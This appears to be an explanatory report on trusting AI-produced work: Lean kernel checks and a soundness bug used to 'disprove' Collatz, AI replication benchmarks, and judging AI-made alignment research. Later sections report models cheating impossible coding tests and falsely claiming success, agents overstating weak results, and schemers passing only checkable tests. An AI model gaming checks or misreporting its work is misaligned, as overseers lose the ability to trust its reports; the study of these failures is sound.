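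Few people write these functions out in full. Most give Lean short commands, called tactics, from which it builds the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof from the beginning. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), notes from a lecture at MIT, describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and however they found it. The author does the hard part and the checker follows a fixed procedure, as with Pratt's certificates for primes.

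Someone who accepts a theorem because Lean checked it relies on three things.

- The kernel has to reject every invalid proof.
- The axioms, which are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, have to be acceptable. Most work in Lean uses three standard ones. An author can add others, including false ones, and can mark a gap with the word "sorry", which Lean then treats as an extra axiom. Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, and the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain that a "sorry" shows up in that list.
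- The formal statement has to mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language.

Lean's logic also differs from the set theory most mathematicians learn. Hales cites a 1997 paper that shows how to translate each into the other, although one direction needs extra assumptions about very large infinite sets.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, runs the Xena Project, which teaches Lean to mathematicians. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to answer before accepting such a proof, especially when AI wrote it:

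1. Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

For many of the papers that OpenAI released in October, nobody had answered all four questions by November. Buzzard had no reason to think that any of the papers would fail.

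Answering the first question requires someone who can read Lean. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that covers all *natural* numbers a, b and c. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, because a false statement can be well formed. But nobody could prove it, so someone who tried would discover the mistake.

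A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose an AI system has to state that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. It writes that for every natural number N there are two different primes p and q above N with (p − q)² ≤ 4. This is correct in ordinary mathematics, but Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, and subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, so 11 − 101 = 0. Any two different primes above N therefore satisfy the condition if p is the smaller. The formal statement means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved, and a proof of it would pass all the kernel's checks.

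Readers can often avoid such traps by relying on Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions that human experts have checked. But some theorems need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, uses more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

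Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. A proof would rule out many mistakes. If the list described one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing, the theorem would be false, and nobody could prove it. But a proof wouldn't rule out a definition that was too broad, because the list would then cover too much and the theorem would be easier to prove.

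Some of the mismatches in OpenAI's release are much simpler. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise and had just supplied some code to go with each paper. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "comes with Lean code" until someone has compared the theorem in the code with the one in the paper. Still, the three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code at all. Counts of the checked papers differ, and DeMillo and Lipton put the number at 162.

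Lean code is a program and could in theory delete a reader's files, so Buzzard first put the Fermat proof in a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the computer. Compiling the code is usually easy, but this proof was so large that his own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Code can compile without proving what it seems to prove, for instance if the author redefined "prime" or added a false axiom. Lean has a tool called comparator that detects this. The reviewer supplies a list of permitted axioms and a separate file containing only the statement, and the tool compares both with the author's work. The reviewer can then ignore most of the author's code, but still has to read the statement.

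### The bug in the kernel

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it's even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it's odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean and an independent checker called nanoda both accepted the proof, but it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, published on 1 August, de Moura (2026) explains that when the kernel processed certain complicated definitions, it built a simplified version and checked that instead. Parts of the original could be lost in the simplification, so the kernel never checked them. An author could hide something invalid there and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. On 28 July, Kiran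 Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a falsehood and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour. The release note from Lean (2026) adds that the trick also worked against comparator.

Nanoda did check the place that the kernel missed, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had a different bug, which its developer had already fixed. The old nanoda also accepted the part of Kumar's proof that escaped the kernel. DeMillo and Lipton blame the double failure on shared blind spots in the two programs, which doesn't fit this account. Another checker, lean4lean, did have the same bug as the kernel, because its developer had copied that part of the design.

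Two days after the fix, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Soon afterwards, however, an OpenAI researcher used a security-focused AI system to look for more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found. A second checker therefore seems to protect well against accidental mistakes, but it protects less against an author who looks for a proof that both checkers will wrongly accept.

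In September, a new version of Lean fixed three further soundness problems, which people had found by using AI to attack the kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced in October that Lean now came with four additional checkers. Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. They also proved that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so con-leche's guarantee depends partly on that kernel. The software that turns con-leche into a working program could also contain bugs, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the two versions match. An invalid proof would have to exploit matching faults in two unrelated sets of tools for both versions to accept it.

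According to *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. This is reassuring about today's agents, but training that rewards every accepted proof could lead future agents to try it unasked.

A reader of a computer-checked proof doesn't have to trust the AI model's reasoning, because a checker with a working kernel rejects a bad argument no matter what produced it. DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to include that reasoning among the things a reader has to believe. They argue that checking by computer never ends the need for trust, because every checker runs on other software that someone has to trust, and they are right about the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. But readers don't need to be certain about any one of them if people using different checkers, compilers and machines all get the same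 result.

A more serious worry is a "Single Point of Collapse". As formal libraries grow, millions of later theorems may depend on one early result, and a single undetected falsehood could be used to prove anything. Lean projects keep their proofs, so people can recheck them after repairing the kernel. But de Moura says the current method for rechecking proofs with outside checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

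### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says where the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, equals zero. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude for months, released a proof of it in 17 million lines of Lean. He published no readable version, explaining that written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at 40 pages a day would take about 17 years.

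The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement, which answers Buzzard's four questions in turn.

| Question | What the communities did |
|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
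| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's version |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | The official kernel, con-leche, its Rust translation and several other checkers all accepted the proof |

The checkers worked on a file of plain data that can't run any code. The answer to the first question is especially strong because Alpöge and Claude didn't write the statement. Other people had already put it in Mathlib for their own reasons. It takes only a few lines there, so a reader who knows what the hypothesis says needs some help with Lean's notation but doesn't have to study thousands of lines of new definitions, as they would for the simple groups.

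Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a Chinese press report, reports that the exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes. The main file proves five theorems using only the three standard axioms. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four concern related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge called the result a proof of the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which Huxiu says is accurate only in the sense of those four theorems. The Lean and Mathlib communities' statement certifies only the original hypothesis.

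Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes *The Guardian*'s report that "experts say the claim checks out". According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), *Quanta Magazine* expected that if the code passed the checks, mathematicians would accept the proof before anyone understood it. Torres also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled the proof independently, told *Scientific American* that it was "an historic moment".

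On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proof of the generalised hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and a specialist had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems. Readable proofs have gone wrong before. The first version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from 1993, contained an error that he needed a colleague's help to repair (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*). For someone who can follow neither proof of the generalised hypothesis, Alpöge's Lean proof is a much better reason to believe it than Masullo's draft.

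### When the proof and the paper differ

Many AI-written theorems come with both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof may not confirm the paper.

Their simplest example is the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof relies on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being non-negative. Both claims are wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 while p(0) is 1. When they asked an OpenAI model to write the same argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A reader who saw only the wrong argument and a note that Lean had accepted its translation would probably believe the argument.

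Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Another estimate in the paper involves a single quantity that depends on the flow, while the Lean version involves two and has a substantially different proof. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code gives no assurance about the paper's argument, but they don't claim that anything in the paper is false.

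This is a good objection to using Lean as a check on a written argument, but it doesn't undermine the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. The functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order, so needing one more probably makes no difference to the main result. The extra derivative could matter a lot to someone who applies the lemma to another problem where only m + 4 derivatives are available, because they would be relying on a result that nobody has formally proved.

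They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, so no procedure can translate every text faithfully. People can still compare one paper with one formal proof, and authors can make that comparison much easier. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) has a Lean proof for each of its own numbered statements and proof steps, and its code repository includes a guide showing which code belongs to which step and where the text and the Lean code differ. AI systems found the proofs and wrote both the text and the Lean code. The human author checked the main definitions and statements in Lean. It seems reasonable to ask for a similar guide from any paper whose authors want the Lean proof to count as evidence for the text.

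Sometimes the formal proof differs because the written one is wrong. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalise a published theorem about quantum versions of interactive proofs. The work took 63 days and 126,367 lines of Lean. An exact translation of the published proof would have failed, so they corrected some of its conditions and error bounds, and they ended up with a stronger version of the theorem.

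### Does somebody have to read a proof?

The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the Riemann proof before the Lean and Mathlib communities had announced their result. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that nobody could claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The objection about certainty is weak, because mathematicians can't confirm most long human-written proofs with full certainty either. It is much harder to answer the objection about understanding, which philosophers and computer scientists have argued about since the 1970s.

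In a 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, DeMillo and Lipton argued that theorems win acceptance only through human readers, and that proofs that computer programs work correctly would never win it because nobody would want to read them. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that the success of proof assistants hasn't refuted this argument. According to the paper, the three accepted that a machine can check a proof but thought that a proof becomes trustworthy only through its readers. The 2026 paper also recalls the philosopher James Fetzer's separate point, from 1988, that a formal proof establishes relations between formal objects but can't establish that those objects correspond to what they are meant to represent. Buzzard's first question deals with the same difficulty.

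In their new paper, DeMillo and Lipton use Euler's formula to show how much work it takes to get definitions right. According to the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2 for any solid with flat faces. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow cube inside it gives 4. Euler had not ruled these out, and mathematicians took about another century to settle on a suitable definition. A proof checker can't do that work, but Lean would have helped Euler because it wouldn't have accepted any proof of the formula for a definition that included picture frames.

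DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that formal provers will always report failure for truly interesting theorems. The computer-checked proofs of the four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture contradict this. Their stronger argument is that a machine-checked proof gives its reader only one piece of information, "verified" or "not verified", whereas mathematicians can learn techniques from a readable proof and apply them elsewhere.

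The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a related worry, also in 1979, about the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Its proof relied on a computer to check far more cases than anyone could work through by hand. Tymoczko held that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it. He thought that mathematicians who accepted the theorem did so partly on experimental evidence that computers are reliable. As an analogy, he imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon. When Simon's arguments become too hard for them, they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

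An AI system that is much more capable than its reviewers resembles Simon. Lean puts the Martians in a much better position, because they have to trust its kernel instead of taking Simon's word. The kernel is small enough for people to study, and anyone can run it. Tymoczko would presumably still say that a proof of 17 million lines isn't surveyable.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a similar complaint from the reader's side in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" and doesn't claim to know that they are true without having studied them. The essay borrows an exercise from Bessis in which readers try to picture a straight line that crosses a circle at three points. Their failure to picture it convinces them that no such line exists. Lean can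 test every step of a proof as strictly as any sceptic, but the reader doesn't go through that experience.

Friedman is right about the experience, but "authority" covers cases as different as believing a famous professor and believing a program whose workings are public, which many people have tried to break, and whose verdict several other programs have confirmed. Most mathematicians also rely on published theorems they have never checked. Nesterov (2026) notes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that no mathematician seems ever to have submitted a paper that meets David Hilbert's strict definition of a proof, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Readers of ordinary papers fill in the missing steps themselves or trust that somebody could.

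### Explaining a proof afterwards

A reader can benefit from being certain that a theorem is true without understanding why. In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below x is off by less than (√x × ln x) / (8π) for any x from 2,657 upward. For x = 10⁴⁰, the formula gives about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes, and the error is less than 4 × 10²⁰. Somebody who needs this bound can now rely on it without understanding Alpöge's proof. The ideas in a result that assumes a conjecture stay valuable even if the conjecture turns out to be false, as DeMillo and Lipton would argue, but the bound would not.

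Insight can also come after the first proof. DeMillo and Lipton note that mathematicians greatly valued Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg's elementary proof of the prime number theorem, even though others had proved the theorem half a century earlier. They cite this as evidence that mathematics isn't only about being first to solve a problem. It is also evidence that a first proof doesn't have to supply everything people want from a proof.

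Some researchers already start with a computer-checked proof and work out the explanation afterwards. In *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), an AI system called AxiomProver received a theorem in ordinary language, found a proof and checked it in Lean. The human authors then had to work through the code, reconstruct the ideas and decide which routine details to leave out. *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026) explains another AxiomProver proof in the same way, and the paper was written without AI. Both papers concern fairly modest results. The recent formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't need this treatment because people had already explained the argument. It follows an exposition from 1995, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). The Riemann proof is much longer than the AxiomProver proofs and has no published exposition.

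Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that computers could do some of the explaining. In the 1980s, Letovsky studied how programmers understand code and built a system that replaced familiar patterns in a program with short references to a library, to make the program shorter and easier to understand. Software might improve an AI-written proof in the same way by finding arguments that the proof repeats and naming each one. There is room for this, since Hales reports that people pruned an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

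A short proof isn't always clear. *Introduction to Lean* describes a tactic that proves 2 + 2 = 4 by having Lean's kernel calculate the answer. The proof is tiny, and in principle a claim that involves checking a million cases could have one almost as short, but it wouldn't show the reader why every case holds. Letovsky acknowledges that size may not be the only thing that matters.

Someone also has to want to explain the proof. People can study a checked proof for years without the risk of discovering that a step is false, but they may also have less motivation to study it. DeMillo and Lipton report that the mathematician Terence Tao worries that undigested AI solutions may discourage people from exploring a problem and finding more instructive ways to solve it. Torres reports that Aaronson expects the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis to stand but thinks extracting its ideas will take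 years.

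## What can stand in for proof when the work is empirical or a matter of judgement?

Lean can check whether a theorem follows from its axioms, but finding out whether a new training method makes a model more honest requires an experiment on how the model behaves. Much of the research AI systems produce consists of experiments, the code behind them and arguments about what the results mean. Scientists have long tested experiments by replication, in which other people repeat the work to see whether they get the same result. Replication is the closest scientific counterpart of the enablement test in patent law, because both depend on whether a reader can succeed by following the author's account.

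Readers who try to reproduce a published result often fail. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites a 2015 project that replicated only 36% of the psychology studies it tested, and a survey of 1,500 scientists in which over 70% had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment.

### What other people need in order to repeat an experiment

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it, because it records only some of the choices the researchers made. A paper might give the model's size and the source of the data, but not how the researchers cleaned the data or when they stopped training. Anyone repeating the work has to guess the rest, and a wrong guess can change the result.

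Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured in *RECLAIM* how success in reproducing a paper's result varies with what its authors release. They chose one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference and fixed in advance what would count as reproducing it. Four AI agents then each tried to reproduce all 100 results.

| What the authors released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
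|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

Each row covers a different set of 33 or 34 papers, so some of the difference may come from the papers. The agents also account for many of the failures. None of them ran on a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In an earlier effort cited by Salunkhe and colleagues, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

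A repeatable report on a machine-learning experiment therefore has to describe the method, state the exact result a repetition should give, and say how close counts as a match. It should include the code, the data, the trained weights and every setting, and state the computing power required, which Salunkhe and colleagues had to estimate for 80 of their 100 papers. Ideally, one command runs everything on a clean machine. In other sciences, the list is longer. Someone repeating an antenna simulation, for example, has to know how the original study modelled the antenna's shape and surroundings, because a simulation with the wrong settings may still run and give plausible numbers.

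### How well AI agents reproduce papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this ability. Researchers at OpenAI gave agents 20 machine-learning papers that a leading conference had selected for special presentation. Without seeing the original code, the agents had to write their own, including a script, reproduce.sh, that would run all the experiments. The researchers then copied each submission to a fresh machine and ran the script, so they could tell real results from numbers that an agent had typed in.

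A human expert could need tens of hours to mark a single submission. Working with an author of each paper, the researchers broke the 20 papers into 8,316 requirements, each small enough for an expert to judge in under 15 minutes. Some requirements cover whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. A language model did the marking and agreed fairly well with human experts. The researchers also collected clarifications from the original authors, because even these prominent papers left out details that a reader would need.

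The best agent in the main test, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning scored 41.4% on the same three after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper.

Much higher scores published in August 2026 come from Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the test in which a model marks the code and nobody runs it. Qwen, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max model, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. Starace and colleagues had warned that scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated. *AgentTime* (2026), published in October, gives results with the scripts run. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.8%, Fable 5.1 scored 35.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 40.1%.

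GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model on both lists, and its score drops by almost 60 points. The comparison is rough, because *AgentTime* covers at most nine runs per model and the conditions differed. Even so, a reviewer who reads an agent's code and thinks it looks right should hesitate to conclude that it produces the result.

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 93 tasks in fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. It also reran every submission from a clean start and marked only what the rerun produced. The best agent, using GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the marks on average but achieved full reproduction, defined as passing 90%, on only 13 tasks. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent achieved full reproduction. Across ten agents, the average score was about 62% for both building the model and running it, but only 43% for showing that the output supported the paper's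 claim.

In the largest effort so far, a 19-day event, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from a 2026 conference. Under Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, they were to identify each paper's claims and log their work on each one. According to Abid's summary in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, automated judges confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim they examined in 266. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was found to be false or disputed. For 242 papers, separate teams got conflicting results.

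Those conflicts show that a single failed replication proves little. The paper may be wrong, or the person or agent repeating the work may have made a mistake. When the repeater is weak, replication has poor completeness as a test, because a lot of correct work fails it.

### What a successful repetition leaves open

Suppose researchers measure a model's honesty by asking it unanswerable questions and counting how often it admits that it doesn't know. Training raises the figure from 40% to 90%, and another laboratory repeats the experiment and also gets 90%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to say "I don't know" when a question is oddly worded. The second experiment can't show which happened, because both laboratories would get 90% in either case.

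Falck and colleagues give separate marks for whether an experiment really tests a paper's claim, because redrawing the paper's graph perfectly isn't the same as replicating the paper. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-6 Astra simulated a device that passes light into an optical chip. The agent earned full marks for running the simulation but 41.9% for validating the result. Rerunning its work would have shown only that the program finished without trouble.

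A reviewer also can't detect a lucky result by rerunning the code. If an author tried many versions of an experiment and reported the best one, the same code on the same data will give the same flattering result. Collecting new data would help, but it takes more work and often more expertise.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, show that agents can do good engineering and still produce poor research. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but both reviewers rejected the papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or made-up datasets, then presented weak negative results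 as real findings. Rerunning their code wouldn't have exposed these flaws. AI reviewers had raised many of the same problems while the work was under way, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

This is early evidence, since it covers only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, which few reviewers can do. Ordinary peer review is a much weaker check. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

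### Why reviewers may miss errors in AI-made safety research

A fuzzy task is one with no clear criterion of success, such as deciding whether an experiment measured the right thing. People can do some fuzzy tasks reliably, like telling whether a photograph contains a bus, but on others their judgement is often wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that tasks of this second kind could undermine a popular plan for making advanced AI safe.

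Under this plan, AI agents do more and more of the alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. The research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues assume the agents doing the research aren't scheming, so their argument doesn't depend on sabotage.

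Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does, so researchers have to rely on substitute measurements, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. They must judge how much these reveal about the behaviour they care about, and people are unreliable at this.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. But Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI agents to be harder to find, for several reasons:

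- Developers train agents on human approval. This removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't, as happened with the misleading programs in Wen and colleagues' experiments.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
- Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.
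- Some arguments about very advanced systems may use concepts that no human reviewer can follow.

Agents may also come to design the measures that other agents use to judge their progress. A flawed measure would then affect every study that relied on it.

Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models produce misleading work. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Neither figure measures how often reviewers miss such errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many are still fairly easy to catch. The claim that they will become harder to catch is a prediction, but the human studies of persuasive wrong answers make it plausible.

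In most sciences, later work corrects bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 persuaded them otherwise. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a judgement that is too optimistic, because a developer could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Researchers can learn from weaker models first, but a method that works on those may fail on a stronger one.

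### Ten sound papers and one shared assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. A reader who treats the papers as independent will think their combined evidence is far stronger than it is.

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. Ten papers each describe a test that a safe model passes 90% of the time and a scheming model passes 30% of the time, and the model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the odds that it is safe become 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1.

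Now suppose the theory behind all ten tests has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model passes as often as a safe one. The odds that the model is safe fall to about 10 to 1, which leaves a 9% chance it is scheming. A hundred more tests based on the same theory would leave that chance at about 9%.

A shared theory is an easy case because a careful reader can see it. Bowkis and colleagues also expect correlated errors from agents that share weights, training data and training methods, and from human reviewers who share the same biases. Ten agents built on one model may all overlook the same flaw. The pattern of errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

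Relying on fewer studies would make the correlations simpler, but if an agent chooses the studies, the reviewer has to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems have proposed Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that record how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These could help with known dependencies, but not with ones nobody has noticed.

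### The remedies and their weaknesses

One remedy is to improve human judgement directly, by selecting and training reviewers, requiring agents to point out their important decisions, or having experts revise their estimates in structured rounds. Bowkis and colleagues consider this useful but insufficient, because people would still be judging work beyond them.

Another approach is to train agents on tasks with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design better tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, an agent can become excellent at predicting their results and still design bad tests. And nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without a way to judge the harder task, which was the original problem. Bowkis and colleagues think the way forward is either a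 theory good enough to predict when skills carry over or better ways of judging the harder task.

The usual proposals for scalable oversight, including debate, aim to improve judging by splitting a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer and then combining the answers. This works well when the conclusion follows logically from the parts. In a safety assessment, some of the parts are still matters of judgement, such as how much we can infer about a large model from an experiment on a small one. The answers are also probabilities that depend on each other, and no existing method combines them satisfactorily. Splitting the question may still be worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

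Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that human reviewers have much less to read. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and more accurate predictions would indicate a better condensation. But if the original conclusions share an error, a version that predicts them perfectly will contain it too.

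### Judging the work and judging how it came about

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* It distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Most real evaluation combines the two. Carlsmith's example is a string theory textbook written by professors. A reader who can't follow the physics can still learn something about the book's quality from who wrote it, how they trained and whether their colleagues respect them.

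When reviewers judge work, they rely on how it was produced more than they may realise. They usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, whereas an AI system may be trying to get a high score. Evidence about the AI's process has to come from how developers trained the model, how it behaves on tasks with known answers, and what researchers can learn about its internal workings. This evidence matters most when a reviewer can't judge the output. But it always requires assuming that the model behaves the same way on work nobody can check, and a scheming model could behave well only on work that people can check.

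Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research has a clear figure to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they can test their interpretation with further experiments. People evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, by thinking and arguing about it, and they often still disagree. It has no clear figure to improve, and experiments can't settle its questions soon enough to be useful.

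Carlsmith thinks most alignment research can be normal science, which people have evaluated fairly successfully for centuries. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to work out how to evaluate AI research in fields like biology, and alignment researchers should be able to borrow their methods. The first goal requires only agents that match the best human researchers, and their work should be easier to judge than that of far more capable agents. Once agents can reliably do experimental research, they could run huge numbers of studies to find out which oversight methods catch errors, and help people apply those methods to conceptual questions.

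This order is reasonable, but it faces several difficulties, some of which Carlsmith raises. The methods from biology may arrive too late if AI research speeds up first. Studies of oversight need questions with known answers, and what works on those may not work in philosophy. Most importantly, somebody has to combine the experimental results into a judgement about risk, and Carlsmith agrees that this is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues would add that even a single honesty test requires a doubtful judgement about what it measures.

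The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of a safety assessment depends on judgements that no experiment can correct before a developer releases the model. The two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues give both sides some support. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering, even in ordinary machine-learning research, where experiments can correct mistakes. But human experts who knew the questions well easily saw what was wrong.

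### Reviewing a safety report

Suppose an AI system has studied a training technique meant to stop models from falsely claiming to have finished tasks. The test used 1,000 tasks that were too hard for the model being trained. Another AI model graded the transcripts and counted 200 false claims before training and 20 afterwards. The system concludes that the technique makes models honest about their work. It supplies the code, the tasks, the transcripts, the grades, both versions of the model and a written argument. The reviewer can run programs and read transcripts but couldn't have designed the study.

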